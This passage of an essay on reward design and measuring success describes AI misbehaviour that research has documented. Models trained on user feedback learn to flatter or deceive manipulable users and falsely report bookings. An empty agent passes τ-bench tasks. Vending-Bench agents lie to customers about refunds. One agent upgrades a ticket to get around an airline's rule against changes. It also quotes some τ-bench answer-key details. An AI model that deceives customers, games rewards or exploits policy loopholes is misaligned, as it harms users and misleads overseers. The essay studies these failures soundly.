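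A model earns the most reward by encouraging only the users who reward encouragement and giving everyone else honest advice. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up only for encouragement and the other 980 only for honest advice. Honest advice for everyone earns 980 thumbs-up and encouragement for everyone earns 20, but giving each group what it prefers earns all 1,000. This behaviour is also hard to notice, because a reviewer who reads 50 of the conversations at random has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the 20.

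Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm in the first setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely reporting success and learned instead to discourage users, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The standard tests also failed to detect the problem when 2% of users were manipulable, since the trained model scored the same as the original.

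The researchers wrote the users' preferences themselves, and they call the third setting unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through training to find manipulable users if they exist, but they don't show how many there are or how far real users would go.

### Hearts from real users

The following year, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot on reactions from real users, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They used the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, often in emotional conversations or as a goodbye. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. Messages without one counted as negative examples, so the label didn't distinguish a user who disliked the answer from one who never reacts to anything.

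The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot. All gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, as judged by reward models based on trained annotators' choices, and they differed only in the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
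| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Training for hearts made the chatbot more cheerful and cut its follow-up questions by about half. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to earn one in the training data. The reward therefore encouraged the chatbot to end conversations.

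This is much milder than what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. But Han and colleagues broke their results down by type of conversation rather than type of user, so they might have missed a change confined to a few vulnerable users. Their reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it could not have penalised the chatbot for saying that the car seat would fit.

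Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, defined as the user still being active in the second week. When the share of a user's first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of staying were 8% higher. Hearts are therefore a fair predictor of repeat custom, which is itself a proxy for customer happiness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

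On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and three days later it started withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and that it included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

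A weighted sum shows how that can happen. Suppose a reply that corrects the user scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the correction wins by 0.75 to 0.63. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattery wins by 0.69 to 0.65. The order flips when the weight on thumbs passes 0.25, and nothing about either reply has changed. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

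According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared the weakness of the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up would be expected to earn them in the trial too. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions and later called this "the wrong call".

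In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it didn't report an experiment that isolated their effect, so it's uncertain how much of the flattery came from them.

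### How much flattery comes from ratings

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Their general result becomes simple if a mistaken user can get only two replies, one that agrees and one that corrects. Let p be the chance that the model agrees before training, Δ the extra reward for agreeing, and β the strength of the training. Afterwards the chance is

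p e^(βΔ) / (p e^(βΔ) + 1 − p).

Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time before training (p = 0.2) and raters prefer the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons. The usual method for turning comparisons into rewards then sets Δ to ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. After training, the model agrees 23% of the time with β = 1, 41% with β = 5, and 65% with β = 10. A slight preference among raters can thus become a strong tendency in the model. If Δ is negative, the same training reduces agreement, and if p is 0, training can't increase it. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop the increase.

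Whether raters prefer agreement depends on who they are and what they are asked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies. In one, which Anthropic gathered from paid workers, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two replies, and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which is good service. But when users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

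Flattery can also start before any rating. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Models usually learn to imitate example answers before they train on preferences. By the end of the imitation stage, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This weakens the common view that people's approval is the main cause of sycophancy. It doesn't rule out that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in GPT-4o's reward contributed to its flattery, because these small models learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected replies, not live users' reactions.

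Giving a chatbot information about the user can make it agree too readily, even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A company that removed every thumbs-up rating from its reward could still end up with a flattering chatbot if it gave it such a profile.

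Designers can also reward accuracy and resistance to pressure separately. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward into five terms, including factual correctness and keeping a consistent position when the user pushes back. This reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points on questions that hint at the answer the user expects. Someone still has to establish which answers are correct, a step that user ratings had seemed to make unnecessary.

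### When ratings deserve trust

One advantage of ratings over the alternatives is that they cost almost nothing to collect. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, with a record of which suggestions people accept. Ratings also come from the people being served. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities.

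Users also find faults that a company's tests miss. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. After two days of watching real use, including feedback, it concluded that the April update was a mistake. A complaint is useful even from an unrepresentative customer, because it points to a case to investigate. An average of complaints and compliments is much more sensitive to who answered.

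A reward based on users' reactions can work when users can check the result, as they can with Composer. Programmers see its code, can run it, and delete it if it's bad, so their reactions depend more on the code than on how the reply is presented. In a live comparison, training on these reactions made edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less common. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice it.

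That was only partly true of Composer's other loophole. The reward penalised bad edits but not missing ones, so the model began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, and it made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed because it tracked the number of edits separately, and then changed the reward. The broken bookings in Williams's experiment would have been even harder to catch from ratings, because users could not see the failure when they rated the chatbot.

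The shop could wait until the father has tried to install the car seat, then ask whether it fitted and whether he was satisfied. It could also choose whom to ask at random, hide the choice from the chatbot, and follow up with those who don't reply. If 100 randomly chosen customers all answered, their mean rating would fall within about 0.3 of the true 3.8 in 95% of samples, whereas the mean of the 800 ratings that left out half of the unhappy customers was off by 0.45. Reaching all 100 would cost far more per answer than a button on a screen, and the father could still be satisfied with a seat he had installed wrongly.

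## Customer service measured by the finished transaction

The shop can check whether its chatbot did the right thing instead of asking the father whether he is happy. If he asked to send the car seat back, the order record should show a return of that seat and a refund to the right card. A program can instantly compare this record with a correct one, and flattering the father doesn't change the result. But somebody has to work out the correct record beforehand.

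### How τ-bench scores a conversation

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built such a test at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. For each task, the researchers also wrote down the correct changes to the database and any facts that the customer needs to hear. When the conversation ends, a program computes the reward:

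r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required fact. Each is otherwise 0, so the test is all-or-nothing, like the success tests for folded shirts.

In one task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent scores 1 if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and includes "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. It scores 0 if it makes the exchange instead or leaves out the second amount.

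The program checks only for the digits, so a message that swaps the two amounts would also pass. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would pass too, although the policy requires confirmation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not mean the service was good.

The researchers put most of their effort into making sure that each task had only one correct outcome. If the instructions didn't mention a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different card each time, and the final database would vary. The researchers therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they were satisfied that no ambiguity was left in them. This makes clear what the customer wants, but the policy can still be ambiguous.

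The policy also mattered much more at the airline than in the shop. Without it, the success rate of GPT-4o, the best model tested, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop. The model did nearly as well in the shop on common sense alone, so a high score there is weak evidence that an agent follows rules.

### Succeeding every time

A company that handles thousands of similar requests needs an agent that gets them right consistently. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If the agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

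pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks.

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at every task. Its pass^1, the ordinary success rate, is 0.75. Its pass^4 is C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70, or about 0.21. A second agent that always succeeds at three quarters of the tasks and always fails at the rest has a pass^1 and a pass^4 of 0.75. The second agent is easier to use safely, because the company can have a person handle the tasks it fails.

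Researchers who test programming agents often use a more lenient measure, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The first agent fails only twice in eight attempts, so any four of them include a success and its pass@4 is 1. Pass@k makes sense when a programmer can run the code and keep the version that works, but an airline can't make several attempts at canceling a passenger's booking and keep only the best one.

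In the main experiment, in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 35.2% of attempts at the airline tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. Scores have since risen a great deal. On 29 October 2026, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, listed Claude Fable 5 first on the airline tasks of a later version of the benchmark, at 79.9%.

Sierra's researchers have responded with harder tests:

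- **τ²-bench:** Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added technical support for phone customers, who have tools of their own. The agent has to talk the customer through some of the steps, and performance drops significantly compared with an agent that can do everything itself.
- **τ-Knowledge:** the agent works for a bank and has to search 698 documents. According to Sierra, a task draws on 18.6 of them on average.
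- **τ-Voice:** customers speak instead of typing. With background noise and varied accents, *τ-Voice* reports that voice agents keep only 30–45% of the capability that agents show in text.
- **τ^τ-bench:** Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, ask an AI developer to build the service agent from a client's records and requirements. The best one, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of simulated conversations. The developers tended to ask the client almost nothing.

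According to ZenML, in May 2026 GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the banking tasks when given one attempt (pass^1) and 20.6% when it had to succeed on all four attempts (pass^4). If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded four times in a row only 2% of the time (0.374⁴), so it must have been reliable on some tasks and rarely succeeded on others.

### An agent that does nothing

Some airline tasks are deliberately impossible. A customer asks to change a ticket that can't be changed under the policy, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The database should then stay unchanged, which is also the result if the agent does nothing.

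Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the agent based on GPT-4o. The customer's booking is the same afterwards whether the agent explains clearly or says nothing, so comparing databases doesn't detect the difference.

This does little harm in a ranking if everybody knows that doing nothing scores 38%. It would matter more if a company used the test as a reward. An agent early in training that tries to help everyone and gets 30% of the tasks right would score higher by doing nothing, much as a car that often crashes can score higher by staying parked. Removing the impossible tasks would fix this, but then an agent that grants every forbidden request would lose no points. The designer could instead require a proper explanation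 of each refusal, but somebody would then have to judge the explanations, and comparing databases was supposed to avoid that kind of work.

Other faults penalise agents that completed the task. τ-bench computes the reward only if the conversation ends in one of the expected ways, such as a transfer to a human or a closing signal from the simulated customer. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that one general-purpose agent was graded in only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for a rival. Grading the agent's remaining conversations on 41 tasks raised its success rate from 30% to 43%, because in some of them it had made the right changes to the bookings but received no credit.

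The answer key can also be wrong. In a case from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a customer cancelled two reservations and asked for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708, but it failed because the key required its reply to contain "1628". Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a public ranking of AI agents, reports known faults in the grading or description of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

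### Upgrade first, then change the flight

A harder case arose when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket, the cheapest kind, wanted to fly two days later. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the correct answer in the test was to refuse. But the policy lets any customer pay to upgrade to a better cabin, where flight changes are allowed. The model proposed to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, and the test counted this as a failure.

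Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". The model's system card, a longer technical report, more cautiously describes the result as "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and discusses the difference between following the letter and the spirit of an instruction. The model also got around the rule another way, by cancelling the booking and making a new one.

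There is a good case that the agent served the customer well. The policy permits each step, and the customer pays the difference in price. An airline employee who knew the rules might suggest the same thing to a passenger in trouble. Even the airline test's designers seem to have valued such solutions. In their 2024 paper, Yao and colleagues illustrate the test with an agent that declines to change a basic economy flight and proposes cancelling and rebooking instead. (Their policy allows a cancellation only under certain conditions, such as within 24 hours of booking.)

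The case against starts from the fact that basic economy is cheap because its tickets can't be changed. Suppose a basic ticket costs $90 and an economy ticket costs $130. A customer who upgrades, changes the flight and stays in economy has paid the extra $40 for a ticket that can be changed, but only once the need arose. Others paid the $40 in advance and may never have needed it. The system card adds that the customer could be moved back to basic economy afterwards. If the airline then refunds the $40, the customer has changed a basic ticket for free, and the ban on changes no longer has any effect.

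Whether the agent succeeded therefore depends on whose objective it was meant to serve:

| Objective | Upgrade, change, stay in economy | Upgrade, change, return to basic with a refund |
|---|---|---|
| The customer wants to fly two days later | Met, for $40 | Met, for nothing |
| The airline wants to be paid for flexibility | Met, though late | Not met |
| The airline wants basic economy passengers to keep their original flights | Not met | Not met |
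| The answer key expects no change | Not met | Not met |

The agent works for the airline, so it has a reason to give the airline's intention more weight than the customer's. But the written policy doesn't show which of the two intentions in the table the airline has. Anthropic found that the model stopped using these routes when the policy included a statement that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. Even without that statement, many employers would expect a new employee to ask a supervisor before using such a route.

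Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, checked the policies of τ²-bench clause by clause and found 15 places in the airline's policy where a competent agent could justify more than one action. On the seven of 50 tasks they affected, GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of attempts, compared with 64.5% on the others. For two weaker models, the gap was only about 5 points. This pattern is consistent with GPT-5 losing points for finding solutions that the answer key didn't allow, but seven tasks with four attempts each are little evidence.

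Cao also found two gaps in the shop's policy, but they caused no harm because the shop's software closes them. Once a customer has modified an order, its status changes and the system rejects further modifications. An airline could program its booking system to refuse flight changes on any ticket that began as basic economy. The airline would still have to decide whether it should refuse a customer who has paid for an upgrade.

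Sierra's next version, τ³-bench, corrected many of the airline tasks. According to Cao, two tasks that depend on the upgrade clause now require opposite decisions, with the agent expected to use the workaround in one and refuse it in the other. The maintainers changed the individual tasks but not the policy's wording. An agent trained on both tasks would be rewarded for opposite decisions under the same rule, and would have to learn from the customer's words which decision earns the reward.

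Corrections like these can change which model looks best. Anthropic made its own corrected version of the airline tasks, which dealt with the loopholes and with other faults in the tasks and their grading:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tie on the original tasks and are 10 points apart on the corrected ones. Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models, so it had an interest in the outcome, but it also submitted the corrections to the test's authors. It advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

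### Refunds in a simulated vending business

A company could avoid writing an answer key for every request by scoring its agent on profit. Andon Labs, a research company, does this in a simulation called Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, buying stock, setting prices and answering email. It is told to maximise its bank balance, and its score is the final balance.

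Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017, compared with $4,967 for Opus 4.5. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., found that Opus 4.6's methods included "lying to customers about refunds". In one case the model offered a customer $3.50 and then decided not to pay. In its own review of the year, reproduced by Claude World, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

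A $3.50 refund lowers the final balance by $3.50 unless it leads to further sales. In a real business it often does, because a customer who has been cheated may shop elsewhere and warn others. In the simulation, refunds are worth paying only to the extent that simulated customers react this way and have time to buy again. On the last day of the year, no later sale can count, so an agent would score higher by keeping the money even if its customers remembered everything.

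The designer could subtract a penalty for every refund that the agent owes and doesn't pay. But somebody then has to decide which refunds it owes. The model's review refers to complaints about "alleged" quality problems, and shops do receive some false complaints. A large penalty would favour an agent that pays everybody who complains, while with a small one, avoiding refunds would still be profitable.

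The profit objective does not fully determine how a model behaves. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive negotiating tactics of earlier models, but that these tactics returned with Claude Fable 5. All of these models had the same goal of a higher balance, so the difference must come largely from the models themselves. But the most scrupulous agents have not earned the highest scores. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a later run in which Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

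### Closed chats at Klarna and T-Tech

Real companies also measure the finished transaction, usually by counting the chats that end without a human employee. The best-known example is the payments company Klarna, whose assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the total, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. TechInformed reports that Klarna credited the assistant with doing the work of 700 full-time employees and cutting the average time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to two.

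In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, announced new investment in human support. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had fallen as a result (Fortune, 2025). The volume, speed and staffing figures had all looked good, but none of them measures whether the customer got the right answer. Siemiatkowski's remark is an executive's judgement and doesn't show how far quality fell or for which customers. Klarna kept the assistant, and by early 2026 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 employees, with human support available to customers who wanted it.

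T-Tech, another company, has published much more detailed results in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026). The team used reinforcement learning to train an agent to answer questions about a scheme that pays customers for inviting friends. They had thousands of old replies from human employees, but rewarding the agent just for resembling them would have taught it to state things it couldn't know, because about a quarter of the factual claims in those replies lacked full support in the documents and records it could see.

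The core of their reward is

p × (0.3 + 0.7c).

Here p is the share of the agent's claims that its evidence supports, and c is roughly the share of the employee's verified claims that the agent's reply also covers. A reply whose claims are all supported but which covers none of the employee's verified claims scores 0.3. A reply that covers all of them but has evidence for only half of its claims scores 0.5. Further terms reward looking things up and penalise breaking the company's rules, missing what the customer wanted, and rambling.

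Both parts are necessary. When the researchers rewarded coverage alone, a second AI model found unsupported claims or similar faults in 76.7% of the agent's answers. Rewarding accuracy alone lowered this to 24.8%, but the share of answers that addressed the customer's need also fell, from 86.8% to 61.8%.

The company then assigned live conversations at random to its old scripted bot or to the new agent, with about 17,500 in each group:

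| Measure | Old bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chats closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed chats with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Employees also spent 30.4% less time per customer. These results are more convincing than Klarna's because assignment was random and the company checked for errors and repeat contacts as well as closed chats. But the agent was compared with a scripted bot, not human staff, and it could only give information. It couldn't issue a refund or change an account.

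Training did worsen one measure. In tests on old conversations, the agent addressed the customer's need in 71.5% of cases, down from 89.0% before training. Choosing by that measure would have been a mistake, because 68.6% of the untrained model's answers contained unsupported claims or similar faults. Resemblance to the human staff was an equally poor guide. Another version, trained to follow the employees' usual way of answering, won 74.2% of the decided comparisons on that quality. But in a trial with real customers, it closed 78.6% of chats without a human, compared with 84.4% for the version the researchers eventually chose.

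Stoianov and colleagues point out that a chat can close without the problem being solved, so they track repeat contacts separately. That measure counts customers who give up and write again the next day, but a customer who gives up for good counts in the agent's favour on both measures unless a reviewer happens to read the conversation.

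## Which ambiguities remain in every case

Anyone who defines success for a shirt, a timetable, a drive or a conversation has to answer the same six questions. The table applies them to one definition from each case: the point test from the folding competition, the four goals behind Boston's start times, CaRL's driving reward in the CARLA simulator, and τ-bench's check of the final records. "Settled" means the definition gives an answer that follows from the task, "arbitrary" means it gives an answer but a different one would be about as easy to defend, and "open" means it gives no answer.

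| Question | Folded shirt | School start times | Safe driving | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does success begin? | Arbitrary: a distance limit for each pair of points | Arbitrary: 8:00 for high schools, 4:00 for elementary schools | Arbitrary: braking counts as comfortable up to 20 m/s² | Settled: the final records match the correct ones |
| How much does each part count? | Arbitrary: one failed condition fails the shirt | Arbitrary: the district picks the weights | Arbitrary: on a 1 km trip, a crash subtracts what 10 metres earn | Arbitrary: one missing fact cancels out a correct refund |
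| Whose judgement counts? | Arbitrary: the organisers' | Settled: the School Committee's, by vote | Arbitrary: the researchers' | Settled: the company's, through its policy |
| Over what period? | Arbitrary: training attempts end once the points are in place | Open: the goals cover the new timetable but not the change to it | Arbitrary: one trip | Arbitrary: until the conversation ends |
| Which effects go unmeasured? | Open: a ridge between the points | Open: the price of after-school care | Open: a passenger's fear | Open: whether the agent explains a refusal |
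| Which exceptions apply? | Open: a tight roll for a suitcase | Open: a parent who would lose her job over a 7:15 start | Arbitrary: none, even for entering the oncoming lane to avoid a hazard | Open: upgrading a ticket in order to change the flight |

Only three of the 24 answers are settled, and all three rely on something that existed before the reward did: a database, a committee and a written policy. But Boston soon withdrew the times its committee had approved, and the airline's policy has clauses that support more than one action.

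Other definitions of the same tasks leave different things unspecified. Physical Intelligence's raters can reject a shirt for a ridge that the point test misses, but the company hasn't published its rule for combining their judgements into one label. If the customer judges the result with a thumbs-up, the period being judged depends on when the button appears. RSS avoids setting a weight for collisions but requires a figure for how hard the car in front might brake.

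### How far apart the sleeves may be

"Neat" is vague, meaning it has borderline cases. Such words give rise to the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle attributed to Eubulides of Miletus and named after the Greek word for a heap. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then after enough repetitions a single grain would still be a heap. Similarly, suppose a shirt with its sleeves 1 centimetre apart is neatly folded, and that moving the sleeves a millimetre further apart never changes that. Repeating this step 300 times would make a shirt with a 31-centimetre gap neatly folded too.

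The argument relies on the premise that a millimetre never matters, which is false for a reward with a 5-centimetre limit. Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, think that vague words also have exact limits, although nobody can discover where they lie. On their view, 5 centimetres is a guess at the true limit. The guess is almost certainly slightly wrong, and surveying more raters would not reveal the right figure.

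Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable ways to make "neat" exact. They call a statement true if it holds under all of them, false if it fails under all of them, and otherwise neither. If the acceptable limits run from 3 to 7 centimetres, a gap of 2 centimetres is neat, a gap of 9 is not, and "a gap of 5 is neat" is neither true nor false. Oddly, this makes "some exact gap is the largest neat one" true, because it holds under every acceptable limit, even though no particular gap is the largest neat one under all of them.

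Neither theory supplies the number, but supervaluationism suggests a gentler reward. The designer could pay for a gap of g centimetres according to the share of acceptable limits that it meets:

reward = (7 − g) / 4 for gaps between 3 and 7 centimetres.

Narrowing the gap from 5.05 to 4.95 centimetres then adds 0.025 to the reward, instead of the 1 it would add under the single limit. The designer still has to choose 3 and 7, and has no better reason to pick 3 than 2.9, but an error of a millimetre in either figure now barely changes any shirt's reward.

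### The vehicle in the park

A designer can anticipate sleeve gaps, but in 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a kind of gap that nobody can foresee. People rarely hesitate over the word "gold", but if a metal passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation, their past usage would not determine what to call it. Waismann called this the porosity of concepts. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), William Kneale suggested the English name, "open texture". In *Open Texture*, Margalit summarises the reasoning that no set of rules can fix a term's use in all situations, because we can't envisage them all.

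A competition's point test has the same problem with a poncho, which has no sleeves to bring together. A person judging the poncho would notice that the definition doesn't cover it, but a program would apply its formula anyway. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly distinguish between there being no answer about whether a word applies and our not knowing the answer. This distinction matters for a theory of meaning, but it doesn't change the number the robot receives.

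The best-known example comes from law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concludes that a rule has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones. Situations do not arrive "neatly labeled, creased, and folded", so somebody has to decide whether the rule applies to the doubtful cases.

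Hart returned to the park in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that rule-makers can't settle everything beforehand because they don't know which combinations of facts will occur, and as a result their own aims are incomplete. A council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet matters more than cars and buses, but not whether it matters more than a child's electric toy car, because nobody has thought about one. When the toy car turns up, the council makes a new choice, and its aim becomes more definite. Similarly, before the folding robot's buried collar, the researchers may have had no decision about collars to write down.

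Hart warned that freezing a rule's meaning settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". A reward function does this because it assigns a number to every situation. Lawmakers can instead require drivers to take reasonable care and let a court decide later what that meant on a particular road. Hart thought exact rules work best where one consideration outweighs nearly everything else, as in the ban on killing. That fits the experience with rulebooks for self-driving cars, where only human safety had an undisputed rank.

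Defining "vehicle" more exactly can make a no-vehicles rule worse. *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code* (Blackman, 2010) quotes a federal definition that covers every "artificial contrivance" people can use for transport on land. Blackman points out that this definition includes baby carriages and wheelchairs.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that words don't settle even the core cases unless we know what the rule is for. He asked whether the ban would keep out a working army truck that local patriots wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also imagined police enforcing a law against sleeping in railway stations by arresting a passenger who dozed off upright while waiting for a late train, and a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. Only the passenger had slept, but a judge considering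 the law's purpose would fine the man with the blanket.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers the station example because the passenger is clearly asleep, whereas a truck on a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle. But he thinks both examples undermine Fuller's theory of language, since they are striking only because the words' own meaning conflicts with the rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies instead, nobody would have mentioned the vehicle rule. A reviewer for Jotwell, who had agreed with Hart, as most legal theorists seem to, sided with Fuller after reading Schauer's essay.

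Like the man with the blanket, the airline passenger who upgrades a ticket to change the flight follows the words of the rule but may defeat its purpose. Claude stopped using such routes when the policy stated what it was meant to prevent, which supports Fuller's view that purpose matters and shows that a designer can supply some of it. But a statement of purpose also has an open texture. Read literally, a ban on every path to a changed flight would also stop the agent from rebooking passengers after the airline cancelled their flight.

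Law has a further safeguard because the people who apply it can make exceptions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No ambulances in the park?* discusses Richard Fallon's version of the park rule, in which an ambulance reaches the gate after somebody inside has had a heart attack. One response is that the rule does exclude the ambulance, but the gatekeeper should let it in anyway. With an automatic reward, nobody is there to allow an exception, so an agent that made a sensible one during training would lose points.

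### Contracts with missing terms

Economists know the same difficulty from employment and trade. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every situation, and in practice nobody can write one. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out exceptions that the parties surely intend, such as not requiring delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

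Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match most of them to a problem in reward design:

- People can't think of every contingency, and designers overlook side effects.
- Drafting takes time and money, and so does engineering.
- Courts can't verify some facts, and some rewards are beyond what current training methods can use.
- The parties may leave a gap on purpose and renegotiate when they know more, as designers do when they plan to revise a reward.

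They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They acknowledge that comparing a robot to a worker is imperfect, because workers have interests of their own and a robot starts with only the goal its designer gives it. But once that goal differs from what people want, the robot and its owner have conflicting aims, much like a worker and an employer.

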